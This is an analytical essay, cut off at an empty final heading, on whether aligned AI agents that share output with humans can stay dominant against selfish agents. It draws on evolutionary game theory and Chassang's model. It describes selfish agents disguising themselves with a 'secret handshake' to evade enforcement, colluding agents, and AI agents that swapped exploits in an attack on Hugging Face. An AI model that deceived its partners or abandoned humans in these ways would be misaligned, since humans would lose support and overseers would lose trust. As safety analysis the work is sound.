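# Whether an Early Majority of Aligned AI Agents Could Lock In Norms That Preserve Humans

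## What it would mean for an aligned majority to last

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks on its own and deals with other agents. If such agents come to make most of the decisions about who gets which resources, human welfare will depend on what they do with their output. Suppose most of them start out following a *human-preserving norm*, a rule that agents leave humans alive and provided for, even though this somewhat slows the agents' own growth. An agent that follows the norm counts here as *aligned*, whatever its motive. A *selfish* agent puts everything it has into its own growth and gives humans nothing. Selfish agents will keep appearing, because models drift, developers retrain them, thieves steal and alter them, and new firms enter the market. Whether aligned agents can still remain the majority is a question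 about populations, of the kind that biologists and economists study with a branch of mathematics called evolutionary game theory.

### The argument that selfish agents win

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the main argument that an aligned majority would not last. He argues that natural selection is likely to shape which AI agents spread and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential agents will probably be selfish. Selection can do this without anyone intending it. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by other males because lions with that habit leave more offspring.

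Hendrycks extends natural selection from biology to software using three conditions from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. None of the conditions refers to genes, and Hendrycks finds all three in AI. Agents differ because companies, armies and private users adapt them to different jobs. New versions resemble old ones because developers modify earlier models and reuse their data and designs. Some versions spread faster than others because buyers drop weaker products and rivals imitate stronger ones. Many generations of software could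 pass in minutes, compared with decades for a single human generation.

Selfish agents would spread because they have more ways to profit. An agent told not to get caught can do everything that an agent told never to break the law can do, plus some profitable things that the law-abiding agent can't. So even if careful developers build altruistic agents, Hendrycks expects less careful developers to build agents that outcompete them.

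Critics mostly accept the mechanism. The Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) grants that Darwinian selection is a proven source of selfish creatures and works in computers as well as in living things. They dispute who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI development with domestication, where breeders choose which animals reproduce and can choose the docile ones. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, repeats that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. This seems right as long as humans control it, but Hendrycks expects competition to weaken that control, and the question is harder if he is correct.

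Another reply works even without breeders. Lewontin's conditions imply that some kinds of agent will spread at the expense of others, but not which kinds. That depends on which agents do better, which can depend on who else is around. An agent that discreetly breaks the law has an advantage if everyone keeps trading with it. If most of its potential partners check its record and refuse to trade, the extra options it gets from breaking the law may do it more harm than good. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, built his theory for traits whose success depends on which other types are present and how common they are. This is called *frequency dependence*.

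### A population with two possible endings

A *type* is a kind of agent with a fixed way of behaving. Its *fitness* is the rate at which it multiplies, which for AI means the rate at which people or other agents copy, fund or imitate it. A *mutation* is any event that turns one type into another, and an *invader* is a rare agent whose type differs from the one that dominates the population.

*Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miękisz, 2018) works through an example that goes back to Rousseau. Hunters meet in pairs, and each goes after either a stag or a hare. A stag takes two hunters and gives them 5 units each. A hare takes one hunter and gives him 3. A hunter who goes after a stag while his partner goes after a hare gets 0.

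Let *x* be the share of stag hunters in a large population that pairs up at random. A stag hunter then earns 5*x* on average, and a hare hunter always earns 3. The two are level at *x* = 3/5. If 70 per cent of the population hunts stag, stag hunters earn 3.5 and multiply faster than hare hunters; at 50 per cent they earn 2.5 and dwindle. The *replicator dynamics*, the standard equation for such populations, turns this into a rate of change:

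d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(5*x* − 3)

The last bracket is the difference in fitness between the two types. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) makes change slow when either type is rare and stops it when one is absent.

The same equation can arise from imitation, without births or deaths. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains, it results if each player occasionally looks at a random other player and, if that player earned more, switches to their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Imitation may be the more realistic route for AI. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), an economist's model of this problem, discusses an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reports give no sign that the agents made full copies of themselves, but the agents did pass exploits and plans to one another on a message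 board, and some persuaded others to join in.

In the stag hunt, a population that starts with more than 60 per cent stag hunters moves towards all stag, and one that starts with fewer moves towards all hare. Each of these ranges is a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting mixes from which selection leads to the same end state, and the border between them is a *tipping threshold*. The hare basin is larger even though everyone would be better off hunting stag, so an end state can be better for everyone and still be hard to reach or keep.

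Maynard Smith's test for whether a population can drive out a rare invader has two parts. Write π(A|B) for what a player of A earns against a player of B. A strategy I is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

- π(I|I) > π(J|I), so the invader does worse against the incumbents than they do against each other; or
- π(I|I) = π(J|I) and π(I|J) > π(J|J), so the two tie against incumbents, but the incumbents do better than the invaders when they meet an invader.

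Stag and hare both pass, since 5 is more than 3 and 3 is more than 0. The clause about ties matters a good deal for norms. If invaders earn exactly what everyone else earns, selection does not remove them, and their numbers can grow by chance until they meet others of their kind and start to earn more.

Maynard Smith remarked that this kind of stability need not be global, so a population may settle into different states depending on its initial composition. The hope for an early aligned majority depends on this possibility. If the game among AI agents has two stable end states, which agents are there first could decide which one the population reaches.

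A population of AI agents might have only one stable state. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Miękisz's numbers, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. In a population that is 99 per cent cooperators, a cooperator averages 2.97 and a defector 4.96. Defectors also earn more at every other mix, so there is no threshold above which a cooperative majority is safe. Hendrycks writes that complete altruism is evolutionarily unstable, which is right for a game like this but not for the stag hunt. Much of the disagreement about AI populations is over which of the two games they resemble, and whether anyone can change that.

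### Three things "lasting" could mean

The claim that an early majority would lock in the norm may mean that if a few selfish agents appeared, they would do worse than average and die out. Evolutionary stability covers this case, but it guarantees less than the word "stable" suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that a strategy is evolutionarily stable if and only if it has an invasion barrier, a share of mutants below which the incumbents always do better. The theorem sets no minimum for this barrier. In the stag hunt, the barrier is 40 per cent. If the stag is worth 3.01 per hunter instead of 5, all-stag is still evolutionarily stable, but a third of one per cent of deserters is enough to bring it down.

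A stronger claim is that an aligned majority would recover from a large shock. Whether it does depends on how much of the majority is left. If 30 per cent of an all-stag population switches to hare overnight, the remaining 70 per cent are enough for the population to return to stag. If 45 per cent switch, the remaining 55 per cent fall below the threshold and eventually switch too. Shocks of that size are rare among hunters but easier to imagine among AI agents, because so many run on the same few models, and one bad update could change all the agents in a model family on the same day.

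The strongest claim is that the majority lasts even if mutation never stops. The replicator equation can't test this because it never introduces a type that is absent. Under that equation, a population of pure cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma stays cooperative forever, but only because no first defector ever appears. Suppose instead that each of ten stag hunters has a one per cent chance, every round, of switching to hare, and that half of them switching together is enough to tip the whole group into hunting hare. The chance of that in any given round is about one in 40 million, but it will eventually happen if the rounds never stop. Theorists therefore study where a population spends its time in the long run. They call a state *stochastically stable* if the share of its time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mutations become very rare.

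A larger group takes longer to tip. With a hundred hunters, the chance that enough desert at once to tip the group is practically nil. This result depends on the hunters making their mistakes independently, which agents from one *lineage* (AI instances that share an inherited policy) often will not do.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) say that an important feature of the long-term future is locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty about how it will turn out before that time and much less afterward, with far fewer possibilities still having a real probability. They prefer this to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, in which lock-in makes key aspects of the future almost impossible to change. Ord's definition requires deciding who should be able to make the change, which is awkward when the candidates are AI systems built to dislike making it.

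On Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in, repelling one invader locks in very little if a thousand more are coming. Surviving endless mutation comes much closer, although the outcome doesn't have to last forever, since they are mostly concerned with outcomes that last for millions of years. They also allow that something can be stable against some disturbances and not others. An aligned majority might withstand slow drift but still fall if a leading model were stolen, and knowing that is more useful than arguing over whether the majority is "stable".

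They also count human extinction as a lock-in event. A model population that becomes selfish can become aligned again after enough mutations, but this would not bring back humans who died in the meantime. Aligned agents could therefore dominate 90 per cent of the time in the long run, and humans could still go extinct during a selfish period.

### A majority of what?

So far the share *x* has counted every individual equally. That works for hunters, who are all about the same size, but AI agents can differ widely in computing power. Suppose 900 of a thousand agents are aligned, but the other 100 control 70 per cent of the computing power. If every agent is equally likely to be encountered, nine out of ten encounters involve an aligned partner. If encounters happen in proportion to computing power, only three out of ten do. With a threshold of 60 per cent, the aligned majority would last in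 the first case but not in the second.

The right measure of a majority depends on how aligned agents restrain selfish ones. If they do it by refusing to trade, the measure is their share of the trades a selfish agent would like to make, and if they do it by force, it is military power. Finnveden and colleagues use the latter measure. They argue that a majority of the world's economic and military powers could set up an institution able to defend itself for millions of years. The number of aligned agents hardly matters in this case, because a group with that much power could manufacture as many loyal agents as it wanted.

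Counting agents can also overstate how secure the majority is. A million agents running on one model can trade as separate parties, but a faulty update or the theft of the model's weights would affect them almost as if they were a single agent.

### Why humans are harder to protect than fellow agents

Evolution has produced plenty of cooperation, and it is tempting to expect the same here. The trouble is where the benefit goes. Let *s* be the cost of the norm, the share of an aligned agent's output that goes to humans and not to its own growth, and let every agent produce one unit. An aligned agent then has 1 − *s* to grow with, and a selfish agent has 1. Set beside the two classic games:

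| Game | Everyone cooperates | Nobody cooperates | Lone deserter among cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Giving a share to humans | 1 − *s* | 1 | 1 |

In the stag hunt and even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a community of cooperators outgrows a community without any. Individual cheats may do well, but groups full of cheats do badly, so competition between groups can favour cooperation. Chassang contrasts his problem with a well-known account of human cooperation by Boyd and colleagues, in which punishing cheats harms the punisher but benefits the group, because groups whose members keep cooperating do better. Giving to humans doesn't benefit the group in this way. Even a group in which every agent is aligned grows more slowly than a selfish group. With the payoffs from the table, the replicator equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = −*s* *x*(1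 − *x*), which is negative at every mix, so agents that share with humans and do nothing else have no basin of attraction.

The usual biological remedies, which Hendrycks reviews, don't help much either. Reciprocity requires that humans have something to offer in return, and he thinks they won't once AI systems are far more capable than people, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. Favouring relatives would lead AI systems to favour one another, since humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Selection between groups would favour groups made up only of AIs, unless the humans in a mixed group contribute their share. All three could make AI agents cooperate with one another while leaving humans out.

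The reciprocity point applies only while humans still own the hardware, pay the bills and choose which models to run. During that time, an agent that looks after them may gain more than *s* in return, so the norm may not be a handicap. Once humans no longer do these things, any protection has to come from how agents treat one another, which is where Chassang's model starts. Its agents can't produce anything alone, so each needs a partner, and a partner can refuse. If enough of them refuse to deal with agents that give humans nothing, selfishness also becomes a disadvantage, and the game can come to resemble the stag hunt again.

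## How large the majority must be, and which rules repel a rare invader

Chassang's model is a game about farms that make beer. Half of the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and an AI agent runs each one by a written set of rules. In each round, after the harvest, the game randomly pairs every barley farm with a hops farm, and the two agents read each other's rules and decide whether to trade. If both accept, each gets beer; otherwise, both harvests go to waste. Each agent then divides its beer between humans, who drink it, and its own expansion.

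Every round some farms die and new ones take their place. An agent's chance of winning a new farm is proportional to the beer it put into expansion, and the new farm inherits the winner's rules. The number of farms stays the same, so one type can spread only if another shrinks. Humans choose the first agents' rules but have no control after that.

In the mathematical version every harvest is one unit. An agent's fitness is the fraction of its beer that it keeps, multiplied by its chance of making a trade. For type *i*,

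*f*ᵢ = (1 − *s*ᵢ) × Σⱼ *x*ⱼ*T*ᵢⱼ

where *s*ᵢ is the fraction that type *i* sends to humans, *x*ⱼ is type *j*'s share of the population, and *T*ᵢⱼ is 1 if types *i* and *j* both accept the trade and 0 if they don't. Writing *f̄* for the average fitness, the replicator equation is

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)/*f̄*

A type spreads if it puts more than the average into expansion and shrinks if it puts in less. The division by *f̄* reflects agents' competition for a fixed number of farms. It affects how fast the mix of types changes, but not the direction of the change.

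Suppose first that aligned agents share with humans and trade with everybody. Every trade goes through, so selfish agents have the same advantage whatever the mix of agents and, as before, no majority is safe. If aligned agents give away half their output and all the farms are replaced once per generation, the ratio of selfish to aligned farms doubles every generation, and a single selfish farm among a thousand grows into a majority in ten generations. If they give away only a tenth, this takes 66 generations.

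### How refusing to trade creates a threshold

Now let the aligned agents refuse to trade with selfish ones. Call the selfish share of the population *u*. A selfish agent can trade only when it happens to meet another selfish agent, which it does with probability *u*, and it keeps everything, so its fitness is *u*. An enforcer trades when it meets another enforcer, with probability 1 − *u*, and keeps 1 − *s* of the result, so its fitness is (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*). Enforcers spread if

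(1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) > *u*

which rearranges to *u* < (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*). The aligned share, 1 − *u*, therefore has to be above **1/(2 − *s*)**.

| Share of output sent to humans (*s*) | Aligned share needed | Aligned agents per selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 10 |

The more a norm requires enforcers to give away, the larger the majority they need, because their only advantage is finding partners more often. If the two types are equally common, they trade equally often, and the enforcers fall behind because they give away some of their beer. An agent that gives away half has to trade twice as often as a selfish agent to keep up, so there must be two enforcers for every selfish agent. One that gives away nine tenths has to trade ten times as often. Even if the norm requires giving away almost nothing, enforcers must make up at least half the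 population, so a plurality of aligned agents isn't enough.

As in the stag hunt, the outcome depends on the starting mix. With *s* = 0.5, a population with 30 per cent selfish agents recovers, because enforcers earn 0.35 and selfish agents earn 0.30. At 40 per cent selfish, enforcers earn 0.30 and selfish agents earn 0.40, so the population eventually becomes entirely selfish.

The refusals also reduce what humans receive. At the two-thirds threshold, a third of the enforcers' meetings are with selfish agents and produce nothing, so humans receive 0.22 units per farm, compared with 0.33 if the same aligned agents had traded with everyone. Humans receive less now, but the flow is more likely to continue.

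### Layers of enforcement come apart from the top

The discussion so far has assumed only two types of agent, but an agent can also lose its rules one at a time. It may keep sharing with humans but stop checking its partners. The obvious remedy is to add a rule that agents must also refuse partners who don't check, and then perhaps another to protect that rule.

Chassang describes an agent's rules as a list of yes-or-no entries that form layers. Layer 0 is sharing with humans. Layer 1 is trading only with agents that have layer 0, layer 2 is trading only with agents that have layer 1, and so on. His Proposition 1 is that if every agent's rules stop at some finite layer, the population can't be evolutionarily stable and still give humans anything.

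The proof considers a mutant that drops the highest layer any agent has, say layer 3, and keeps the rest. Only an agent with layer 4 would refuse the mutant for this, and no agent has layer 4, so the mutant keeps every partner it had. It is also less choosy, which can only bring it more trades. It therefore does at least as well as the agents it came from, whatever the mix of agents, and selection never pushes its numbers back down relative to theirs. Evolutionary stability requires the population to return to its original state, so this population is not evolutionarily stable. Once layer 3 has disappeared, agents can drop layer 2 without losing anything, then layer 1. When only the sharing rule is left, an agent that drops it gains *s*.

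The second half of the proposition is that an all-selfish population is evolutionarily stable. A lone mutant that shares with humans has at most 1 − *s* to expand with, while everyone around it has 1, and a lone mutant that refuses selfish partners has no one to trade with.

This shows that agents *can* drop the top layer without doing worse, but not that they soon will. If two types do equally well, only chance decides between them. In a population of *N*, a single mutant that does as well as the rest takes over with probability 1/*N*, as *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) notes for cooperators who don't punish in a population of punishers. With a hundred agents, it would take about a hundred such mutants on average before one took over. If only chance is at work, a large population could keep its enforcement for a long time.

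The problem is harder in human societies because punishing someone usually leaves the punisher worse off. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out in *Why People Punish Defectors* that punishing people who fail to punish only moves the problem up a level. In their proposed solution, high-level punishment is needed so rarely that punishers lose almost nothing by it, so even a weak tendency to copy the majority can maintain it, which in turn maintains punishment at every level below.

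### How generous agents let selfish ones in

The most dangerous kind of erosion looks harmless. Suppose some *simple enforcers*, which share with humans and refuse selfish partners but have no further layers, lose the refusal rule and become *unconditional sharers*. As long as no selfish agents are present, the two kinds behave identically and both keep 1 − *s* every round. They earn the same against simple enforcers and the same against unconditional sharers, so simple enforcement fails Maynard Smith's test for evolutionary stability. Humans notice no change because they get as much beer as before.

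Suppose a selfish agent enters this population. Simple enforcers refuse to trade with it but unconditional sharers don't, so its chance of a trade is roughly the sharers' share of the population, and it keeps everything it makes. Everyone else trades every round and keeps 1 − *s*. The selfish agent therefore spreads if enforcers make up less than *s* of the population. If a norm requires agents to give up a tenth of their output, a tenth of the population must enforce it to keep rare invaders out, and if it requires half, half must enforce it.

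Selfish agents also speed up the erosion. An enforcer that meets a selfish agent loses a round, while an unconditional sharer trades with it and grows. Unconditional sharers therefore gain on enforcers while any selfish agents are present, even if those agents are dying out, so each defeated invasion makes the next one easier.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this kind of sequence an indirect invasion. Their example is tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Players who always defect can't invade a tit-for-tat population if the game goes on long enough. But players who always cooperate can drift in because they do equally well there, and once there are enough of them, defectors can invade by exploiting them. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* finds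 the full loop in finite populations, from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back.

### A rule that partners must share

Chassang solves this by adding a top rule that also applies to itself. A norm enforcer has every finite layer and trades only with agents that have all of its rules, including this one. He states in Proposition 2 that a population of norm enforcers is evolutionarily stable.

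A norm enforcer has every rule on the list, so any mutant lacks at least one, and every norm enforcer refuses to deal with it. If mutants make up a small share *ε* of the population, they can trade only with each other and earn at most *ε*. The norm enforcers earn (1 − *s*)(1 − *ε*), which is more than the mutants earn as long as *ε* is below (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*), the same barrier as before. The selfish mutant is the worst case because it keeps everything it makes. A mutant that still shares with humans but has stopped checking its partners earns only (1 − *s*)*ε*, and would need to be half the population before it could spread.

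Dropping a rule now costs the agent nearly all its partners, which is why the unravelling can't start. But unconditional sharers, who still look after humans, are now on the wrong side of the boycott, and selfish agents can trade with them. Whether the stricter rule helps depends on how many of them there are. With Chassang's payoffs, two starting populations end in opposite ways:

| Cost of the norm (*s*) | Enforcers | Unconditional sharers | Selfish agents | If the enforcers are simple enforcers | If they are norm enforcers |
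|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% | 10% | Selfish agents take over | Selfish agents die out |
| 0.1 | 40% | 55% | 5% | Selfish agents die out | Selfish agents take over |

In the population with the costly norm, simple enforcers at first earn 0.45, more than the selfish agents' 0.40 but less than the unconditional sharers' 0.50. The enforcers' share of the population therefore gradually falls below half, and the selfish agents start to gain. Norm enforcers avoid this because their boycott leaves the unconditional sharers with 0.20. The sharers decline quickly, and the norm enforcers pass two thirds of the population before the selfish agents can catch up.

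When the norm requires agents to give up little, the boycott is what makes norm enforcers lose. Simple enforcers need to be only a tenth of the population, and they are 40 per cent. Norm enforcers at 40 per cent cut themselves off from most of the population and earn 0.36, while selfish agents trade with the unconditional sharers and earn 0.60. The selfish agents win even though 95 per cent of agents start out sharing with humans. A rule that protects an established majority can therefore defeat the agents who follow it while they are still a minority.

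In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) finds a similar conflict between rules written in plain English. In his game, one player at a time decides whether to split a sum with another or keep it all, and a language model reads both players' written strategies to work out how each would treat the other. One of his nine strategies, the "cooperation coalition", refuses to share with selfish players or with anyone who subsidises them. This stops unconditional sharers from spreading by drift, since they then earn strictly less than conditional sharers even when no selfish players are left. Another strategy, "chivalry", treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer, so it retaliates against the coalition. Under strong selection, about 80 per cent of random starting mixes ended with the unconditional sharers gone, and the rest ended with chivalry protecting them.

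The selfish strategy came last in Glass's tournament, but his game favors sharing much more than Chassang's does. Glass's players share with one another, and with his payoffs, receiving one share makes up for giving about five. Agents that send beer to humans, by contrast, never get any back.

The proof of Proposition 2 does not require the norm to be good for anyone. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, show that when agents can see each other's types, in most games only types that treat different partners differently can be evolutionarily stable. They also show that such types can sustain any symmetric outcome that gives the players more than the lowest payoff their opponents could force on them. An agent in the farming game that no one will trade with earns zero, so almost any norm qualifies, including one that costs 90 per cent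 of output and one that forbids giving humans anything. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, similarly found that a rule that expels cheats, then members who fail to expel cheats, and so on, can hold a group to wasteful behaviour as well as useful behaviour. This is encouraging for an aligned majority, because a norm can survive even though it slows the agents' growth. But whichever norm gets established first may be hard to remove, even if it is the wrong one.

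### What partners have to see

Proposition 2 requires agents to see each other's *rules*, not just their conduct, because a norm enforcer and an unconditional sharer act alike until a selfish agent offers them a trade. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players see only each other's moves, and García and van Veelen report that no strategy is safe from indirect invasion. Chassang suggests that agents who can't inspect each other's rules could respond to observed choices instead, but this would again leave some room for unconditional sharers to invade. Someone would have to send out decoy selfish agents to find out who still refuses them.

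It's easier to imagine AI agents reading each other's rules than people doing so, and game theorists have studied programs that do this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses two of them. CliqueBot, the purest case of a rule that partners must share, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It would reject a program that did the same thing in slightly different code. DupocBot cooperates if it can find a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. This lets it cooperate with programs unlike itself, but it also accepts programs that cooperate with everybody, so nothing stops them from spreading by drift through a population of DupocBots.

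Full access to a partner's code is rare in practice. Duclaux and colleagues note that an agent may only be able to send queries to another model, or may only know that they come from the same company. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, replicator dynamics led to more cooperation when programs could learn more about each other. They consider this a danger because they are concerned about collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check one another. Transparency could help selfish agents find each other, just as it helps aligned agents.

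Language models can read rules that no one could check by proof, and they mostly agree on what the rules imply. Glass had three models judge the same 81 pairings, and any two agreed on 94 to 98 per cent. But all five disputed pairings involved higher-order questions, such as whether a strategy counts as subsidising selfish players, and norm enforcers depend on these judgements.

Chassang's proof covers only mutants that choose from a fixed list of rules, and the norm enforcer has every rule on that list. Plain language has no such list, so an agent might keep every rule its partners check for and add an exception they don't check for. Glass similarly notes that his results hold only for a given pool of strategies, because someone can always design a strategy that recognises a particular opponent and treats it differently.

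The most troubling mutants behave well in front of everyone except each other. The economist Robson called this a "secret handshake" in 1990. In the farming game, mutants with a signal that norm enforcers miss could pass as norm enforcers, share with humans after trading with real ones, and keep everything after trading with their own kind. They would earn 1 − *s* from trades with norm enforcers and 1 from trades with each other, so they would spread however rare they were. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) lets agents deceive each other about their type and finds that a population still has to play efficiently to be stable. If efficiency means the most growth for the agents, an aligned population isn't efficient, because its members would grow faster if they all stopped sharing. Proposition 2 avoids this problem only by assuming that no mutant can disguise itself. Some selfish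 agents will certainly try to, and how much deception enforcement can tolerate is a separate question.

### What happens if agents can choose their partners

Chassang's agents meet at random and get one chance per round, so a selfish agent loses its whole harvest whenever it meets an enforcer. This setup matters because real agents search for partners and can ask someone else after a refusal.

When nearly everyone is a norm enforcer, enforcers almost always find a partner and keep 1 − *s*. A selfish agent keeps everything but has to find a willing partner, so it spreads if its chance of finding one is above 1 − *s*. Under random pairing, that chance is the selfish share of the population, which starts near zero. If agents could try one partner after another, the chance would rise quickly. For a norm that takes half of output, selfish agents need to be a third of the population to spread when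 everyone gets one try per round, but only about 5 per cent when everyone gets fourteen. If selfish agents could always find each other immediately, they would earn 1 while enforcers earned 1 − *s*, so refusing to deal with them would achieve nothing and the threshold would disappear.

Letting agents choose their partners helps selfish types in some games but not in others. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models agents whose preferences determine both whom they pair with and how they then behave, and finds that selfish preferences don't always prevail, nor do preferences for the efficient outcome. In the farming game, though, two selfish agents that find each other do better than any other pair, so partner choice works against the norm. An aligned majority would have to make it hard for selfish agents to find each other, as well as refuse to trade with them. Shutting them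 out of the marketplaces and directories that agents use to find partners might protect the norm better than millions of separate refusals.

The game also assumes that no one can make beer alone. An agent that could produce more than 1 − *s* of the usual output by itself could ignore a boycott. Chassang accepts that his kind of enforcement can't work if production becomes heavily concentrated, because a large producer that grows its own barley and hops doesn't need partners. He is less worried about a market with only a few suppliers of language models, because many separate agents can run on the same model and still need to trade with one another. That may be true of trade, but if a norm requires giving up half of output, a single bad update to a shared model would push the population past its threshold if it turned just over a third of the agents selfish.

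## What happens when invaders keep coming

An aligned majority could fall to many small accidents as well as to one large one, such as a bad update that turned a third of all agents selfish overnight. Norm enforcers drive out any single rare invader, but Proposition 2 assumes that nothing else goes wrong while they do it. *The Role of Opportunistic Punishment in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Huhh, 2019) recounts the economist Peyton Young's objection that tests of this kind treat shocks as isolated events. Real shocks keep arriving, and enough of them close together can push a population out of a basin of attraction even if it would have survived each one alone.

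### The long run forgets who came first

Suppose each agent in a finite population is either an aligned norm enforcer or selfish, and has a small chance of switching type in every round. Any mix of agents can then turn into any other, though this may take a very unlikely run of switches. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) explains that a process like this has exactly one long-run distribution, which it approaches from every starting point. Over a long enough time, the population therefore spends the same share of its time aligned whether it started out all aligned or all selfish, and a head start affects only how long the first aligned period lasts.

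Stochastic stability is a property of this long-run distribution when mutations are very rare. Chassang explains that it differs from evolutionary stability in the order in which mathematicians take limits. To test for evolutionary stability, they assume an infinitely large population, add a few mutants once and wait. For stochastic stability, they keep the population finite, let time run forever while mutations continue at rate *ε*, and only then let *ε* shrink towards zero.

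The order matters because with any positive *ε*, the population eventually leaves every state it enters, so the outcome depends on how hard each state is to leave.

Two papers brought this method into game theory. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) found that ongoing mutations drastically reduce the number of outcomes a population can settle into. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) studied players who respond to incomplete information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. If mistakes are rare enough, the players typically follow one convention almost all the time.

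### Counting mutations

The simplest way to find that convention is to count how many agents must switch at once to tip the population in each direction. With 100 agents and a norm that takes up half of output (*s* = 0.5), enforcers must make up two thirds of the population for their share to grow. An all-aligned population therefore tips if 34 agents turn selfish at once, while an all-selfish one tips only if 67 agents become enforcers at once.

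The chance that 34 particular agents all switch in the same round is *ε*³⁴, and the chance that 67 do is *ε*⁶⁷. If *ε* is one per cent, the 34 switches that end the aligned state are more than 10⁶⁶ times as likely as the 67 that end the selfish state. This ratio grows without limit as *ε* shrinks towards zero, so the share of time the population spends in the selfish state approaches 100 per cent. Miękisz gives the general rule that, of two resting states, the one that takes more mistakes to leave is stochastically stable.

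The gap narrows if the norm reduces output less. If it reduces output by a tenth, 48 invaders are enough to tip the aligned state, while 53 are needed to tip the selfish one. At *ε* = 0.01, the aligned state is then still about ten billion times as likely to tip in a given round as the selfish one. Enforcers need a larger share to take over than selfish agents do whenever the norm reduces output by any amount.

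### How a lone invader can win by luck

Mutation counting assumes that selection is deterministic, so 33 selfish agents among 100 always die out. In the finite version of Chassang's farming game, farms change hands one at a time and selection only shifts the odds, so a single selfish agent can take over the whole population by chance.

As Huhh points out, this second method also gives the relative amounts of time that a population spends in each state, whereas mutation counting compares only orders of magnitude. The second method assumes that mutations are so rare that each mutant's type either disappears or takes over before the next mutant arrives. The population is then nearly always all of one type. The *fixation probability* φ(S) is the chance that a lone selfish agent's type takes over a population of enforcers, and φ(E) is the chance that a lone enforcer's type takes over a population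 of selfish agents.

Mutants appear at a rate of *Nε* per round in either state. An aligned population therefore turns selfish at a rate of *Nε* × φ(S), and a selfish one turns aligned at a rate of *Nε* × φ(E). In the long run, the population must make as many moves in one direction as in the other. *Nε* cancels out, which gives Chassang's Lemma 1:

long-run aligned share = φ(E) / (φ(E) + φ(S))

It remains to find the two probabilities. Suppose *k* of the *N* farms are selfish. Each type's total investment is its fitness times its number of farms, which is proportional to *k*² for the selfish farms and to (1 − *s*)(*N* − *k*)² for the enforcers. For the number of selfish farms to rise, an enforcer's farm has to die and a selfish agent has to win the new one. For the number to fall, the reverse has to happen. Dividing the probability of a fall by the probability of a rise gives

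*r*ₖ = (1 − *s*)(*N* − *k*)/*k*

With 100 farms and *s* = 0.5, a lone selfish farm is 49.5 times as likely to vanish as to become two. If it does become two, they are 24.5 times as likely to drop back to one as to become three. Selfish farms are more likely to gain a farm than to lose one only when there are at least 34 of them, the same number as before.

A standard formula for processes that move one step at a time gives the chance of getting all the way from one farm to *N*:

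φ(S) = 1 / (1 + *r*₁ + *r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₁*r*₂*r*₃ + …)

where the last product contains *N* − 1 ratios. The product of the first *j* ratios is (1 − *s*)ʲ times the number of ways of choosing *j* things from *N* − 1. By the binomial theorem, the whole sum is (2 − *s*) raised to the power *N* − 1. A similar calculation for the lone enforcer completes the first part of Chassang's Proposition 3:

- φ(S) = (2 − *s*)^−(*N* − 1)
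- φ(E) = ((1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*))^(*N* − 1)

The second probability is smaller than the first by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1). Putting both into Lemma 1 gives a long-run aligned share of

(1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) / (1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1))

which goes to zero as the population grows. For a norm that costs half of output, the numbers are:

| Number of agents | Selfish invaders per takeover | Enforcers needed to reverse it | Long-run aligned share |
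|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 20,000 | 1 in 513 |
| 30 | 130,000 | 7 × 10¹³ | 1 in 540 million |
| 100 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 in 6 × 10²⁹ |

If following the norm takes only a tenth of an agent's output, a population of ten is aligned 28 per cent of the time in the long run, but a population of a hundred is aligned only 0.003 per cent of the time. Enforcers are very good at defending a majority but very bad at regaining one. A lone agent of either type has no partners among the other type, but enforcers must also give away part of their output while their numbers recover. Chassang's remedy is for enforcers to relax their rules when they are few.

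He also checked the result numerically with a third type, agents that share with humans but trade with anyone. In a population of 30, with *s* = 0.5 and 12 farms replaced at a time, norm enforcement still had little weight in the long run when mutations were rare.

### How long the first aligned period lasts

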